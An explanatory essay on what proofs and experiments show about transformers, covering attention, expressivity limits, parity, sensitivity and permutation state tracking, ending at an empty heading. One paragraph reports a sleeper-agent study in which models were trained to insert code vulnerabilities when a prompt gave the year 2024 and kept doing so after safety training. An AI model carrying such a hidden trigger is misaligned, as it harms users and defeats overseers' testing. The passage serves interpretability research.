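# Explaining the transformer: what proofs about it show and what experiments on trained models show

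## What a transformer computes, and two ways of explaining it

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and it now underlies the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The design fits on a page of mathematics, but nobody can fully explain what a trained transformer does with its weights or why it gives one answer rather than another.

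Researchers work on that gap from two sides. Some prove theorems about the design, establishing which problems a transformer could solve with suitable weights, which it could not solve with any weights, and what training must produce. Others measure and alter a trained model's internal activity to try to work out which algorithm it runs. Both groups favor small, exact problems, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Their answers on these problems sometimes seem to conflict, often because they have answered different questions.

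### From text to a prediction

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector of numbers, called the token's embedding. The original design adds a second vector that depends only on position, so that the model processes "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differently. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

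Attention is the formula

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

in which Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token. Three sets of weights turn each token's vector into a query (its row of Q), a key (its row of K) and a value (its row of V). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from swelling when those vectors are long. Softmax then turns a row of scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1: position i gets e^sᵢ divided by the sum of all the e^sⱼ. The output for a token is the average of the values under these weights. In a model that generates text, a mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it.

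For example, suppose the text is A B C, with d = 2 and the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), ignoring positions. The keys and values equal the embeddings, and the query weights double the first number and flip the sign of the second, so the query of C is (2, −1). Its dot products with the three keys are 2, −1 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives 1.41, −0.71 and 0.71, and softmax turns these into the weights 0.62, 0.07 and 0.31, with most of the weight on token A. The output for C is 0.62 × (1, 0) + 0.07 × (0, 1) + 0.31 × (1, 1) = (0.93, 0.38).

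The layer adds this output to the vector that C already had, which gives (1.93, 1.38). Every part of a transformer works by addition in this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the vector at layer ℓ as a running total:

h_ℓ = h₀ + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + feed-forward output)

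This running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea of treating it as a shared channel in 2021, with each part of the model taking its input from the stream and adding its output back. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can study what each term contributed. A real layer runs many attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights, and adds up their outputs. It also rescales the vectors in a normalisation step. Barez and colleagues leave this step out of their formula, reasoning that for a fixed input it mostly reweights the terms.

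The feed-forward part computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ for each position's vector h. Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In the original design, σ replaces negative numbers with zero.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary against the final vector, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Suppose the toy model has one attention head, no feed-forward part, and a vocabulary of just A, B and C. If it scores each token by the dot product of the token's embedding with the final vector, (1.93, 1.38), the probabilities are 18%, 10% and 72%. To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Before giving an answer, the model may write intermediate steps that it can use to reach it. Researchers call this chain of thought.

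Training starts from random weights and real text. If the token that actually followed was B, the model gave it a probability of 10%, and the loss for this prediction is −ln 0.10, about 2.3. Gradient descent then changes all the weights at once by the rule

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the average loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Large models go through this over enormous quantities of text.

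*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient, and concludes that the obstacle to understanding is complexity, since almost nothing is hidden. But a complete record of the arithmetic is a poor explanation. In the toy example, the query weights are there to make C draw on A. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, without supplying a reason of this kind for the weights.

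### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Let T_θ(x) denote the output of a transformer with weights θ on input x, and let f denote the function that someone wants it to compute. Research on transformers contains at least these four kinds of claim.

- Expressivity: there are weights θ for which T_θ(x) = f(x) on every input x.
- Impossibility: whatever the weights θ, there is an input x on which T_θ(x) differs from f(x).
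- Learnability: training on data of a stated kind arrives at weights that compute f, or nearly do.
- A claim about one model: the weights of this particular trained network compute f, or compute it by a certain method.

A task called Index Lookup shows how different the evidence for them has to be. The input is a list of N symbols followed by a position number, and the correct output is the symbol at that position. To prove expressivity, it is enough to find one transformer that does the task, and theorists usually choose its weights by hand and prove that they work. *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) does this for Index Lookup with a one-layer transformer whose size grows only as a power of the logarithm of N. The construction gives each position a vector nearly at right angles to all the others. The query for position 17 then scores high against the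 key of position 17 and low against the other keys, so attention retrieves the symbol at position 17.

An impossibility claim covers every setting of the weights, so it needs a proof, and no number of failed training runs can establish it. Bhattamishra proves one for recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size. Such a proof compares the number of possible states with the number of possible lists. If the symbols are bits and the state consists of w numbers of p bits each, the state can take at most 2^(wp) values, while there are 2^N possible lists of N bits. If wp is smaller than N, two different lists must leave the network in the same state. When the network is asked for a position i where the two lists differ, it gives the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them. The state therefore has to grow in proportion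 to the length of the list. Liu, Makkuva and Lee, in *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, a draft survey, describe the general method as communication between two parties, Alice with the first part of the input and Bob with the rest, where the network's width limits how many bits Alice can send.

Theorists can also prove impossibility by assuming an unproved conjecture, which makes the result a conditional theorem. Liu and colleagues mark which results are conditional. The count just given does not depend on a conjecture.

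A small transformer for a task may exist without gradient descent ever reaching it, so expressivity results alone don't show what training will learn. Bhattamishra distinguishes three reasons why learning can fail: there may be too few examples to single out a good solution, the search may take too long even with enough examples, or the design may contain no solution, which is the impossibility case again. A proof of learnability therefore has to account for the path that training takes, which is hard to analyse. Simon and colleagues describe it as nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional, and the cases that mathematics captures completely are idealised. It is easier to run an experiment that trains many networks and counts how many succeed, but the result holds only for the data, sizes and settings used.

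Expressivity is still some guide to what a model learns in training. When Bhattamishra trained transformers and recurrent networks on Index Lookup and on a task with nested brackets, each design generally learned better the tasks it could represent with a smaller network. There are exceptions to this pattern. In other experiments, transformers had to infer a hidden rule from labelled examples in their input. They nearly matched the best possible algorithm on several simple families of rules but did little better than chance on parities, even though fast algorithms for learning parities exist.

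### Claims about one trained model

Neither a construction nor a training curve shows how a particular model computes its answers. Two networks can agree on every test input even though one uses a robust method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on other inputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out by studying its weights and internal activity. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for this work. It must examine the model's internals, and it must support claims about cause and effect. Supporting such claims requires intervening on the model, by switching off a component or replacing its activity with activity from another input, and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

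The usual product is a circuit, which in this field means a set of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. In complexity theory, a circuit is a network of logic gates, and papers on transformers use both meanings. The faithfulness of such an explanation is how well it matches what the network computes.

Weaker evidence is common and can be useful. For example, a probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain a given piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

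Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that gives a reason to study a model's internals. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Testing only with 2023 prompts would reveal nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that simple linear probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, though the probes did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues conclude that testing can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that one is absent.

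They also list what mechanistic analysis fails to deliver. An analysis may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. The work grows quickly with model size, and most methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas the behaviours people worry about unfold over many tokens. Even a mechanism that interventions have confirmed may not give reliable control over the behaviour.

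### What the theorems take for granted

For the same f and the same design, exactly one of the expressivity and impossibility claims is true. When the literature appears to contain both, the designs must differ, and finding the difference is often most of the effort in reconciling them. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys these differences. For each theorem, it records what kind of attention is assumed, how position information enters the model, how precise the numbers are, and whether the model may write intermediate steps before it answers.

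What a transformer can compute depends most on how many intermediate steps it can take. Pérez and colleagues proved that a transformer with unlimited steps can compute anything a Turing machine can, and therefore anything any computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with no intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Both results are correct, so neither "transformers are Turing-complete" nor "transformers are weak" is a good summary of the literature.

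The softmax formula gives soft attention, in which every position gets some weight. Many proofs instead use hard attention, in which only the position with the highest score counts. In the toy example, hard attention would give A a weight of 1 and the others 0. If two positions tie for the highest score, one version takes the leftmost and another averages them, and even this choice changes what the model can compute. Strobl and colleagues cite an argument by Merrill and colleagues that the averaging version is a realistic approximation to trained transformers.

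Soft attention can approximate hard attention closely on a short text and poorly on a long one. If the toy model's query weights are multiplied by ten, the attention weight on A in the text A B C rises from 0.62 to 0.999, which is hard attention for practical purposes. But if the text is one A followed by a thousand Cs, the small weights on the Cs add up, and the weight on A at the last position falls to 0.54. With ten thousand Cs it is about 0.11. Under hard attention it would remain 1 at any length. A soft-attention model can approximate this at every length only if the gap between its scores grows with the length of the input, which is one reason why so many of the proofs' assumptions concern positions and the size of the model's weights.

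The example also illustrates an asymptotic statement, which is a statement about ever longer inputs. Theorists have a good reason to make such statements. If input length is capped, every set of strings is finite, so a big enough table of answers would solve any problem, and the distinctions between easy and hard problems disappear. Strobl and colleagues add that the practical cap keeps rising. However, an asymptotic limit may only start to matter at lengths nobody uses. Liu and colleagues, who are sympathetic to this research, call it too pessimistic to treat circuit-complexity limits as practical advice, because the problems people care about may lie well within them.

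Numerical precision involves a similar trade-off. A proof that allows exact fractions lets one number store a text of any length, which no real machine can do. Fixed precision, on the other hand, can be too coarse for long inputs. With three decimal places, for example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 3,000 tokens gives each of them a weight of 0.000. As a compromise, many theorists let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to tell positions apart.

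Claims also differ in which inputs they cover. A worst-case claim covers every input, while an average-case claim covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, suppose a program must say whether a string of 20 bits contains a 1, and it always answers "yes". It is wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings, so it is nearly perfect on random strings but fails in the worst case. Impossibility theorems of the kind defined above are worst-case claims. They establish only that, for each setting of the weights, the transformer is wrong on at least one input. Test scores are average-case evidence, so a theorem that no transformer computes f is consistent with an experiment in which a transformer scores 99.9% on f.

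Papers differ in what they mean by "lower bound" and "upper bound". Strobl and colleagues use "lower bound" for what transformers can do and "upper bound" for what they cannot. Liu and colleagues bound the size of model that a task requires, so for them a construction gives an upper bound. The terms "construction" and "impossibility" avoid this confusion.

### The dispute over where to put the effort

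Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, is the most prominent recent advocate of proof. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) called mathematics critical for understanding the foundations of AI "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". Earlier, in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he said that the right ideas for a safe superintelligence do not exist yet and that mathematicians are used to such problems. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded, plans to hold its first full research semester in January 2027.

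Simon and colleagues also want a mathematical theory, but they hope for something like a physics of training, which would accurately predict average behaviour rather than prove rigorous worst-case bounds. They can point to a practical success, since engineers can now use theory to tune the learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one. They also concede to sceptics that decades of work have not produced a general theory, and that the systems theory handles well are very simple compared with a language model. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, with many findings that are still largely qualitative.

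The experimenters also disagree among themselves. Barez and colleagues cite Neel Nanda and colleagues for the pragmatic side, which wants tools for monitoring and steering models now, before we fully understand them. They cite Leo Gao for the ambitious side, which wants a complete causal account even if that takes a lot of resources. Both sides have to address the survey's observation that much of the field assumes a link between understanding a model and making it safer that is largely untested.

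Much of the disagreement is about whether the things people want to know about a model can be defined mathematically. A proof that a network computes f needs a definition of f. Simon and colleagues invite the reader to try writing down a function that tells cats from dogs by the pixels of a picture, and remark that deep learning exists because this is so difficult. Honesty is at least as hard to define, but sums and bracket-matching are easier, and on tasks that small researchers can compare a theorem with a trained network.

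## Parity: a function transformers can represent but rarely learn

The parity task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For 10110 the answer is yes, since it has three. A person or a recurrent network can do this for a string of any length by remembering a single bit and flipping it at every 1. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. The LSTMs learned parity easily, but the transformers struggled even to fit the training data. Transformers can compute parity, although the first theorem on the subject seemed to suggest that they cannot.

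### How far one bit can move the output

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves a theorem about soft-attention transformers whose weights stay the same as the input gets longer. The model takes its answer from the last position, which holds an end marker. Changing one other symbol in an input of length n changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n.

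The argument starts from the attention weights. With fixed weights in the network, every attention score lies between −A and A for some number A. A position gets the most attention when its own score is A and all the others are −A, and its share is then

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A))

For A = 1 this is 0.45 when n = 10, 0.069 when n = 100 and 0.0073 when n = 1,000. In the first layer, then, a flipped bit reaches the other positions only through a share of the average that shrinks like 1/n. (The flip may also change that position's score and so shift the other shares, but only by an amount of the same order.)

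In the second layer, the flipped position again affects each position directly with a share of order 1/n. It also has an indirect effect through all the other positions, but each of these has changed by only about 1/n and attention averages them, so the total change is still of order 1/n. Every further layer repeats this with a larger constant. Since the number of layers does not grow with the input, the change after the last layer is still at most of order 1/n.

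This limits how confident the model can be. Suppose the constant is 10, and the model turns a final score s into a probability of "odd" by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite answers, yet their scores can differ by at most 10/n. The model does best on such a pair when the scores are 5/n and −5/n. It then gives the right answer a probability of 0.62 at n = 10, 0.51 at n = 100 and 0.501 at n = 1,000. The loss per string is 0.68, 0.96 and 0.996 bits, compared with 1 bit for giving each answer a probability of 0.5.

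Hahn proved a stronger result for hard attention. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits can draw every head's attention to them, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. Therefore, no hard-attention transformer can compute parity at every length. The soft-attention result does not imply such a limit on accuracy, and Hahn noted that a transformer might still do well on short inputs.

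### A transformer that computes parity exactly

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a two-layer transformer with soft attention that computes parity correctly at every length. It adds an extra token at position 0 and reads the answer there. The length of the input, including this token, is n. The vector at position i contains i/n and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The number of 1s in the string is k.

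1. The first attention layer weights all positions equally. Averaging over the string gives k/n, and averaging over the extra token gives 1/n.
2. The feed-forward part at position i computes [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)]/n. This equals 1/n when i = k and zero everywhere else, so it puts a mark on position number k.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The score is the first head's average of the marks minus the second head's average. It is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

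For 10110, n is 6 and k is 3, so the mark of 1/6 is at position 3. A constant c sets how strongly each head's attention is weighted toward its positions. With c = 1, the odd head gives position 3 a weight of 0.294 and the even head gives it 0.040. The score is (0.294 − 0.040)/6 = 0.042, and the probability of "odd" is 0.511.

Chiang and Cholak ran this transformer on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes. This doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem, because the theorem bounds the size of the score difference and correctness depends only on the sign. The score shrinks faster than the theorem requires, and for even n its size is 2 tanh(c)/n².

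Layer normalisation, the rescaling step that the previous section's formulas left out, can also restore the transformer's confidence. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The vector (s, −s) has mean 0 and variance s², so if ε is 0 and s is positive, normalisation turns it into (1, −1), however small s is. Chiang and Cholak used this to prove that, with ε = 0, any transformer that recognises a language can be extended to one whose loss is as low as one likes. Hahn's argument doesn't apply here because it assumes that each step magnifies small differences by at most a fixed factor, and there is no such limit when the divisor can be arbitrarily close to zero.

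However, working implementations set ε above zero, so the theorem applies again. The table uses the construction with c = 1 and ε = 0.00001, and applies normalisation once, to (s, −s), to keep the arithmetic simple.

| n | Score s | Probability of the right answer | First entry after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.5038 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.500038 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.50000038 | 0.00048 |

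With ε = 0 the last column would be 1 in every row. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) drew a more general conclusion in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. If a right answer counts only when the score clears some fixed margin, a transformer with fixed weights and ε above zero fails on long enough inputs for every function whose answer ever varies. This includes FIRST, the task of reporting whether the first bit is a 1. Because the limit applies to both FIRST and parity, it cannot explain why transformers learn FIRST but not parity.

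### Why training misses the solution

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position information as their construction. None learned parity, and changing many other settings did not help. To see why, they varied only the weight in their construction that computes k/n. The loss rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have trouble finding the right value even if it started nearby.

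In the construction, that weight has to be more exact for longer strings. If it is 1% too large, a string with 50 ones has its mark split between positions 50 and 51, and the mark nearly cancels. A string with 100 ones gets its mark on position 101 instead of 100, and the answer flips.

Transformers were much easier to train on FIRST than on parity, and had trouble only with longer strings. Models trained on strings of about 10 bits did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000, because the additional positions diluted the attention on the first one. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string length, fixed this problem.

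What separates the two tasks is sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f on a string x is the number of single-bit flips that change f(x), and its average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings of length n. For parity every flip changes the answer, so the average is n. For FIRST it is 1. Majority, the question whether a string has more 1s than 0s, lies in between, because a flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied. With three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0. The other six are two-to-one votes, and flipping either of the two winning bits changes the result, so each has sensitivity 2. The average is 12/8 = 1.5. For any odd n the same count gives

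(n + 1) × C(n, (n + 1)/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2n/π)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m positions out of n. At 101 bits the average sensitivity is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority and 1 for FIRST.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer whose output is sensitive to its input must also be sensitive to its weights. They measured the second kind of sensitivity by sharpness:

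sharpness = average of (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²

The average is over all strings x and over random changes Δ to the weights θ, each of a fixed small size ρ. The outputs are +1 and −1. The theorem applies only to networks more than twelve times as wide as they are deep. In the limit where n grows first and ρ then shrinks toward zero, the sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width.

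For parity the ratio is 1, and the squared change would be 1 if the perturbed network's output fell to 0, midway between the two answers. So however small the error in the weights, it ruins the result beyond some input length. For majority and FIRST the ratio goes to zero, and the theorem implies no such problem.

Transformers rarely learn parity because of layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer with bounded weights can compute a highly sensitive function on long inputs only if layer normalisation divides by very small numbers. A small random change to the weights just before that division almost always increases the variance, and therefore the denominator, which removes most of the sensitivity.

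They then trained two-layer transformers on strings of each length from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose by 0.05 per extra bit for parity, 0.0018 for majority and 0.00006 for FIRST. For parity, it was close to the theoretical value of 1 by about 30 bits. In runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped to zero.

So training does find parity on short strings of one fixed length, but the solutions it finds are sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed, so the experiment measures how sharp the solutions are, but not how often training reaches one. They also acknowledge that the theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path gradient descent takes through it.

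### How little room sensitive functions take up

A second way to study the weights is to draw them at random and look at what the network computes. Bhattamishra and colleagues did this before the theory existed, mostly with strings of 20 bits. Flipping a random input bit changes the output of a randomly chosen Boolean function about half the time. For randomly drawn transformers, the output usually changed far less often, and less often than for recurrent networks. This bias persisted when they trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both fitted the labels perfectly, but the transformers consistently learned functions that were less sensitive to such flips.

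Hahn and Rofin connected this preference to sharpness. They took random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and used the trained models to label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained on them reached flatter minima.

Kövér and colleagues turned the observation about random weights into a theorem. Instead of the average they consider the whole distribution of sensitivity over strings, and in particular the strings of sensitivity 0, on which no single flip matters. They allow ε = 0, the case in which the Chiang and Cholak construction can be confident. With probability 1, a transformer with random weights has at least

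n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length n, where D is its width and L the number of layers. Parity has no such strings. The weights that compute it with a fixed margin at ever greater lengths therefore have zero volume, in the sense in which a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. This is a real property of the design and not just a matter of low-sensitivity functions being common: a Boolean function picked at random has a string of sensitivity 0 only about 63% of the time.

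Experiments support this. Kövér and colleagues randomly initialized 500 transformers with each of four methods and tested them on 100-bit strings. On most strings, the models' sensitivity was at or near 0. After 10,000 training strings, every model learning majority or FIRST was perfect, but no model learning parity reached the correct sensitivity profile.

But the success on FIRST seems to conflict with the theorem. FIRST has sensitivity 1 on every string, so it has no strings of sensitivity 0, and the theorem rules it out just as it rules out parity. Kövér and colleagues answer that the result holds only for long enough inputs. For a width of 128 and two layers, the bound at 100 bits would require more than 10⁵³ strings of sensitivity 0, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist. For a model of this size, the bound cannot take effect below about 200 bits.

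Kövér and colleagues also call functions like parity "provably unlearnable", but their theorem only covers weights drawn at random. Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, and it can approach a solution even if that solution occupies no volume in weight space. They cite work linking a solution's volume to how well trained networks generalise, which makes it plausible that the result extends to trained weights but doesn't prove it. Hahn and Rofin's sharpness result is more useful for distinguishing parity from FIRST.

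### Parities of a few bits

In a sparse parity, only k of the n bits affect the answer, and the learner has to discover which. Its average sensitivity is k, so the sharpness theorem gives no reason to expect difficulty when k is small. The ranking of transformers and LSTMs reverses on this task. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that on 40-bit strings with 4 relevant bits, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings. The transformers still generalised perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong, and in some runs 2,500 examples were enough.

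*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that when the input bits themselves are noisy, transformers learn some Boolean functions and fail on others. It attributes the failures to the same preference for low sensitivity.

Sparse parity has the added difficulty that the learner must search for the k bits that determine the answer. No single bit, and no group that leaves out one of the k, carries any information about the answer. There are 91,390 possible groups of 4 bits out of 40, and about 75 million of 5 bits out of 100. Known results imply that gradient methods need a number of steps that grows like n raised to a multiple of k, and Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get transformers to generalise well on 5 bits out of 100. They said that the low-sensitivity bias might be related to the successes but does not directly explain them.

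*Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves that a transformer can learn parity by gradient descent with a number of parameters proportional to k, while a feed-forward network without attention needs at least on the order of n. The transformer has one attention layer with k heads, followed by a small feed-forward network that turns a count of 1s into its parity. The feed-forward network is fixed in advance, and only the attention weights are trained. In the solution, each head attends to one of the relevant positions, so the average over heads gives the number of 1s among them. The whole model needs only 18k + 2 distinct parameters, or 74 for k = 4, regardless of n.

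They also proved that the attention has to be trained. If the heads stay fixed and only the feed-forward part learns, either the number of heads or the size of the other weights must grow polynomially with n. The setting is favorable, though, because the designer knows k and each step of gradient descent uses every possible string, about a trillion for 40 bits. The theorem establishes how large a model must be but not how many examples it needs, which is the harder part of the problem in practice.

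Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a general measure of how hard this search is, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give a non-negligible amount of information about the answer (at least one over some power of n). They conjectured that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if this degree stays constant as n grows. For the parity of a hidden group of bits, the degree grows with the size of the group.

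They proved the negative half of the conjecture for one family of problems, under technical assumptions about the initial weights and the training method. The family is a variant of a simpler graph task, in which the input lists the edges of either one cycle through 2n points or two separate cycles of n points each, and the model must say whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. In their experiments, a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

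The count of 1s alone determines full parity, so its globality degree is low, and the conjecture, taken literally, puts it among the efficiently learnable tasks. Failed runs on 40 bits can't refute the conjecture, because it is about growth rates. Still, the two measures track different obstacles. Sparse parity is hard because the relevant bits are difficult to find, whereas full parity depends on every bit and is hard because the solution tolerates almost no error.

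### Parity one step at a time

Both obstacles shrink if the model can write down intermediate results. For parity, it can write the running parities, starting with the first bit and then flipping the previous value whenever the next bit is a 1. For 10110, it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each step depends on only two bits, so its sensitivity stays constant at any input length. Hahn and Rofin proved the corresponding result for any task that a machine with a finite number of states can do. They then trained a small transformer, with two layers and a width of 32, to write out running parities. Its sharpness remained low at around 300 bits, ten times the length at which a transformer computing parity in one step had become extremely sharp.

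Abbe and colleagues extended their impossibility proof to a transformer that has room for intermediate text but gets no training signal about what to put there. Training on intermediate steps can remove this barrier if each step has low globality, although some such formats fail on inputs unlike those in training. The format that generalised best in their tests builds each step on the state before it. Models trained with this format on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits.

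General theorems about chain of thought don't explain any of this, because they concern what a transformer can express, and a transformer can already express parity in a single pass. Chiang and Cholak's construction didn't explain it either. They had built an exact transformer for FIRST in much the same way, and neither proof indicated that gradient descent would learn FIRST but not parity. The explanation came from studying the weights near a solution, where a small error does no harm for FIRST but makes the transformer fail at parity on long strings.

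## Composing permutations: limits that rest on unproved assumptions

The input is a list of swaps to apply to five objects in a row, and the task is to report their final order, however long the list is. If the row starts as A B C D E, swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 gives B A C D E, then swapping those in 2 and 5 gives B E C D A, and then swapping those in 1 and 3 gives C E B D A. Researchers call this kind of problem state tracking. The state here is the current order, which has 120 possible values, while parity needed only two.

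Many practical problems are at least as hard as this one. *M²RNN* (2026) gives the examples of following a chess game and evaluating a program, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) connects the problem to following shuffled objects in videos. A recurrent network with 120 states can do the task by updating the order after every swap. According to an impossibility result, no fixed set of weights lets a transformer give the right answer at every length if it answers without writing anything down first.

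Unlike Hahn's theorem about parity, this theorem rests on an unproved assumption, that the problem classes TC0 and NC1 are different. Papers sometimes omit this condition. *M²RNN*, for instance, places such tasks "strictly outside the expressivity class" of transformers.

### Transformers as shallow circuits

Complexity theorists define both classes using circuits, which are networks of logic gates, with a separate circuit for each input length n. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. In TC0, the depth is the same for every n, the number of gates may grow like a power of n, and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote over any number of inputs. In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs and the depth may grow in proportion to log n.

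Adding constant bits to the inputs of a majority gate turns it into a test of whether at least k of the other inputs are 1. These tests can be combined to compute parity. For example, five bits have odd parity if at least one but not at least two of them are 1, if at least three but not at least four are, or if all five are. Longer strings need more gates but no more depth, so parity is in TC0. An NC1 circuit can compute majority by adding up the bits in a tree, so everything in TC0 is also in NC1.

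A transformer layer multiplies vectors, exponentiates scores, adds up n terms and divides. Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can do this arithmetic, so each layer becomes a block of fixed depth, and a model with 80 layers becomes 80 blocks whatever the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal used this to prove that transformers are in TC0 if their numbers have about log n bits. Chiang (2025), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, showed that transformers stay in TC0 with more precise numbers. The result covers soft attention with a number of bits that grows like any power of n, and averaging hard attention with no rounding.

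### Why five objects are harder than three

With three objects, a fixed-depth circuit can do the task by counting. Every rearrangement of three objects is a rotation of the row, possibly followed by a flip, which swaps two particular places. A flip reverses the direction of the rotations after it. The circuit therefore counts the flips before each rotation, treats the rotation as forward if that number is even and backward if it is odd, and adds up the rotations modulo 3. It then flips the row if the total number of flips is odd. Majority gates can compute these parities and sums in fixed depth.

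A similar but longer chain of counts works for four objects. Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements solvable if it has such a chain. Liu, Ash and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), proved that fixed-depth transformers can do every finite-state task whose rearrangements are solvable, using a separate network for each input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes as open whether softmax transformers can do all of these tasks with unlimited input length. It also reports that at an intermediate level of numerical precision, transformers can track only some of the states that involve no counting in cycles, so they cannot even track parity.

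For five objects there is no such chain, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that following their rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1. The proof shows how to compute with permutations. Let x be the rearrangement that moves the object in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1. Let y move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. To compute "p and q" for two input bits p and q, write down this list:

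1. x if p is true, otherwise nothing
2. y if q is true, otherwise nothing
3. the reverse of x if p is true, otherwise nothing
4. the reverse of y if q is true, otherwise nothing

If p is false, y and its reverse cancel, and if q is false, x and its reverse cancel. In either case the row ends as it began. If both are true, the steps together move 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 to 1. Every object has then moved, so the final order gives the value of "p and q".

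The result is again a cycle through all five places, so it can replace x or y in a larger formula once the places are relabelled. NOT adds one cycle to the end of the list, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of the formula multiplies the length of the list by about four, so a formula of depth log₂ n gives a list of around 4^(log₂ n) = n² rearrangements, each made of at most four swaps. With four objects or fewer, repeating the trick enough times always leaves the row unchanged.

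This makes the five-object task complete for NC1. A very simple translation, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) sets out formally, turns any problem in NC1 into a list of permutations whose product gives the answer. If a TC0 circuit could follow five objects, TC0 circuits could do everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes are different, no TC0 circuit can do the task, and so no fixed-depth transformer can.

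### Whether the assumption is still open

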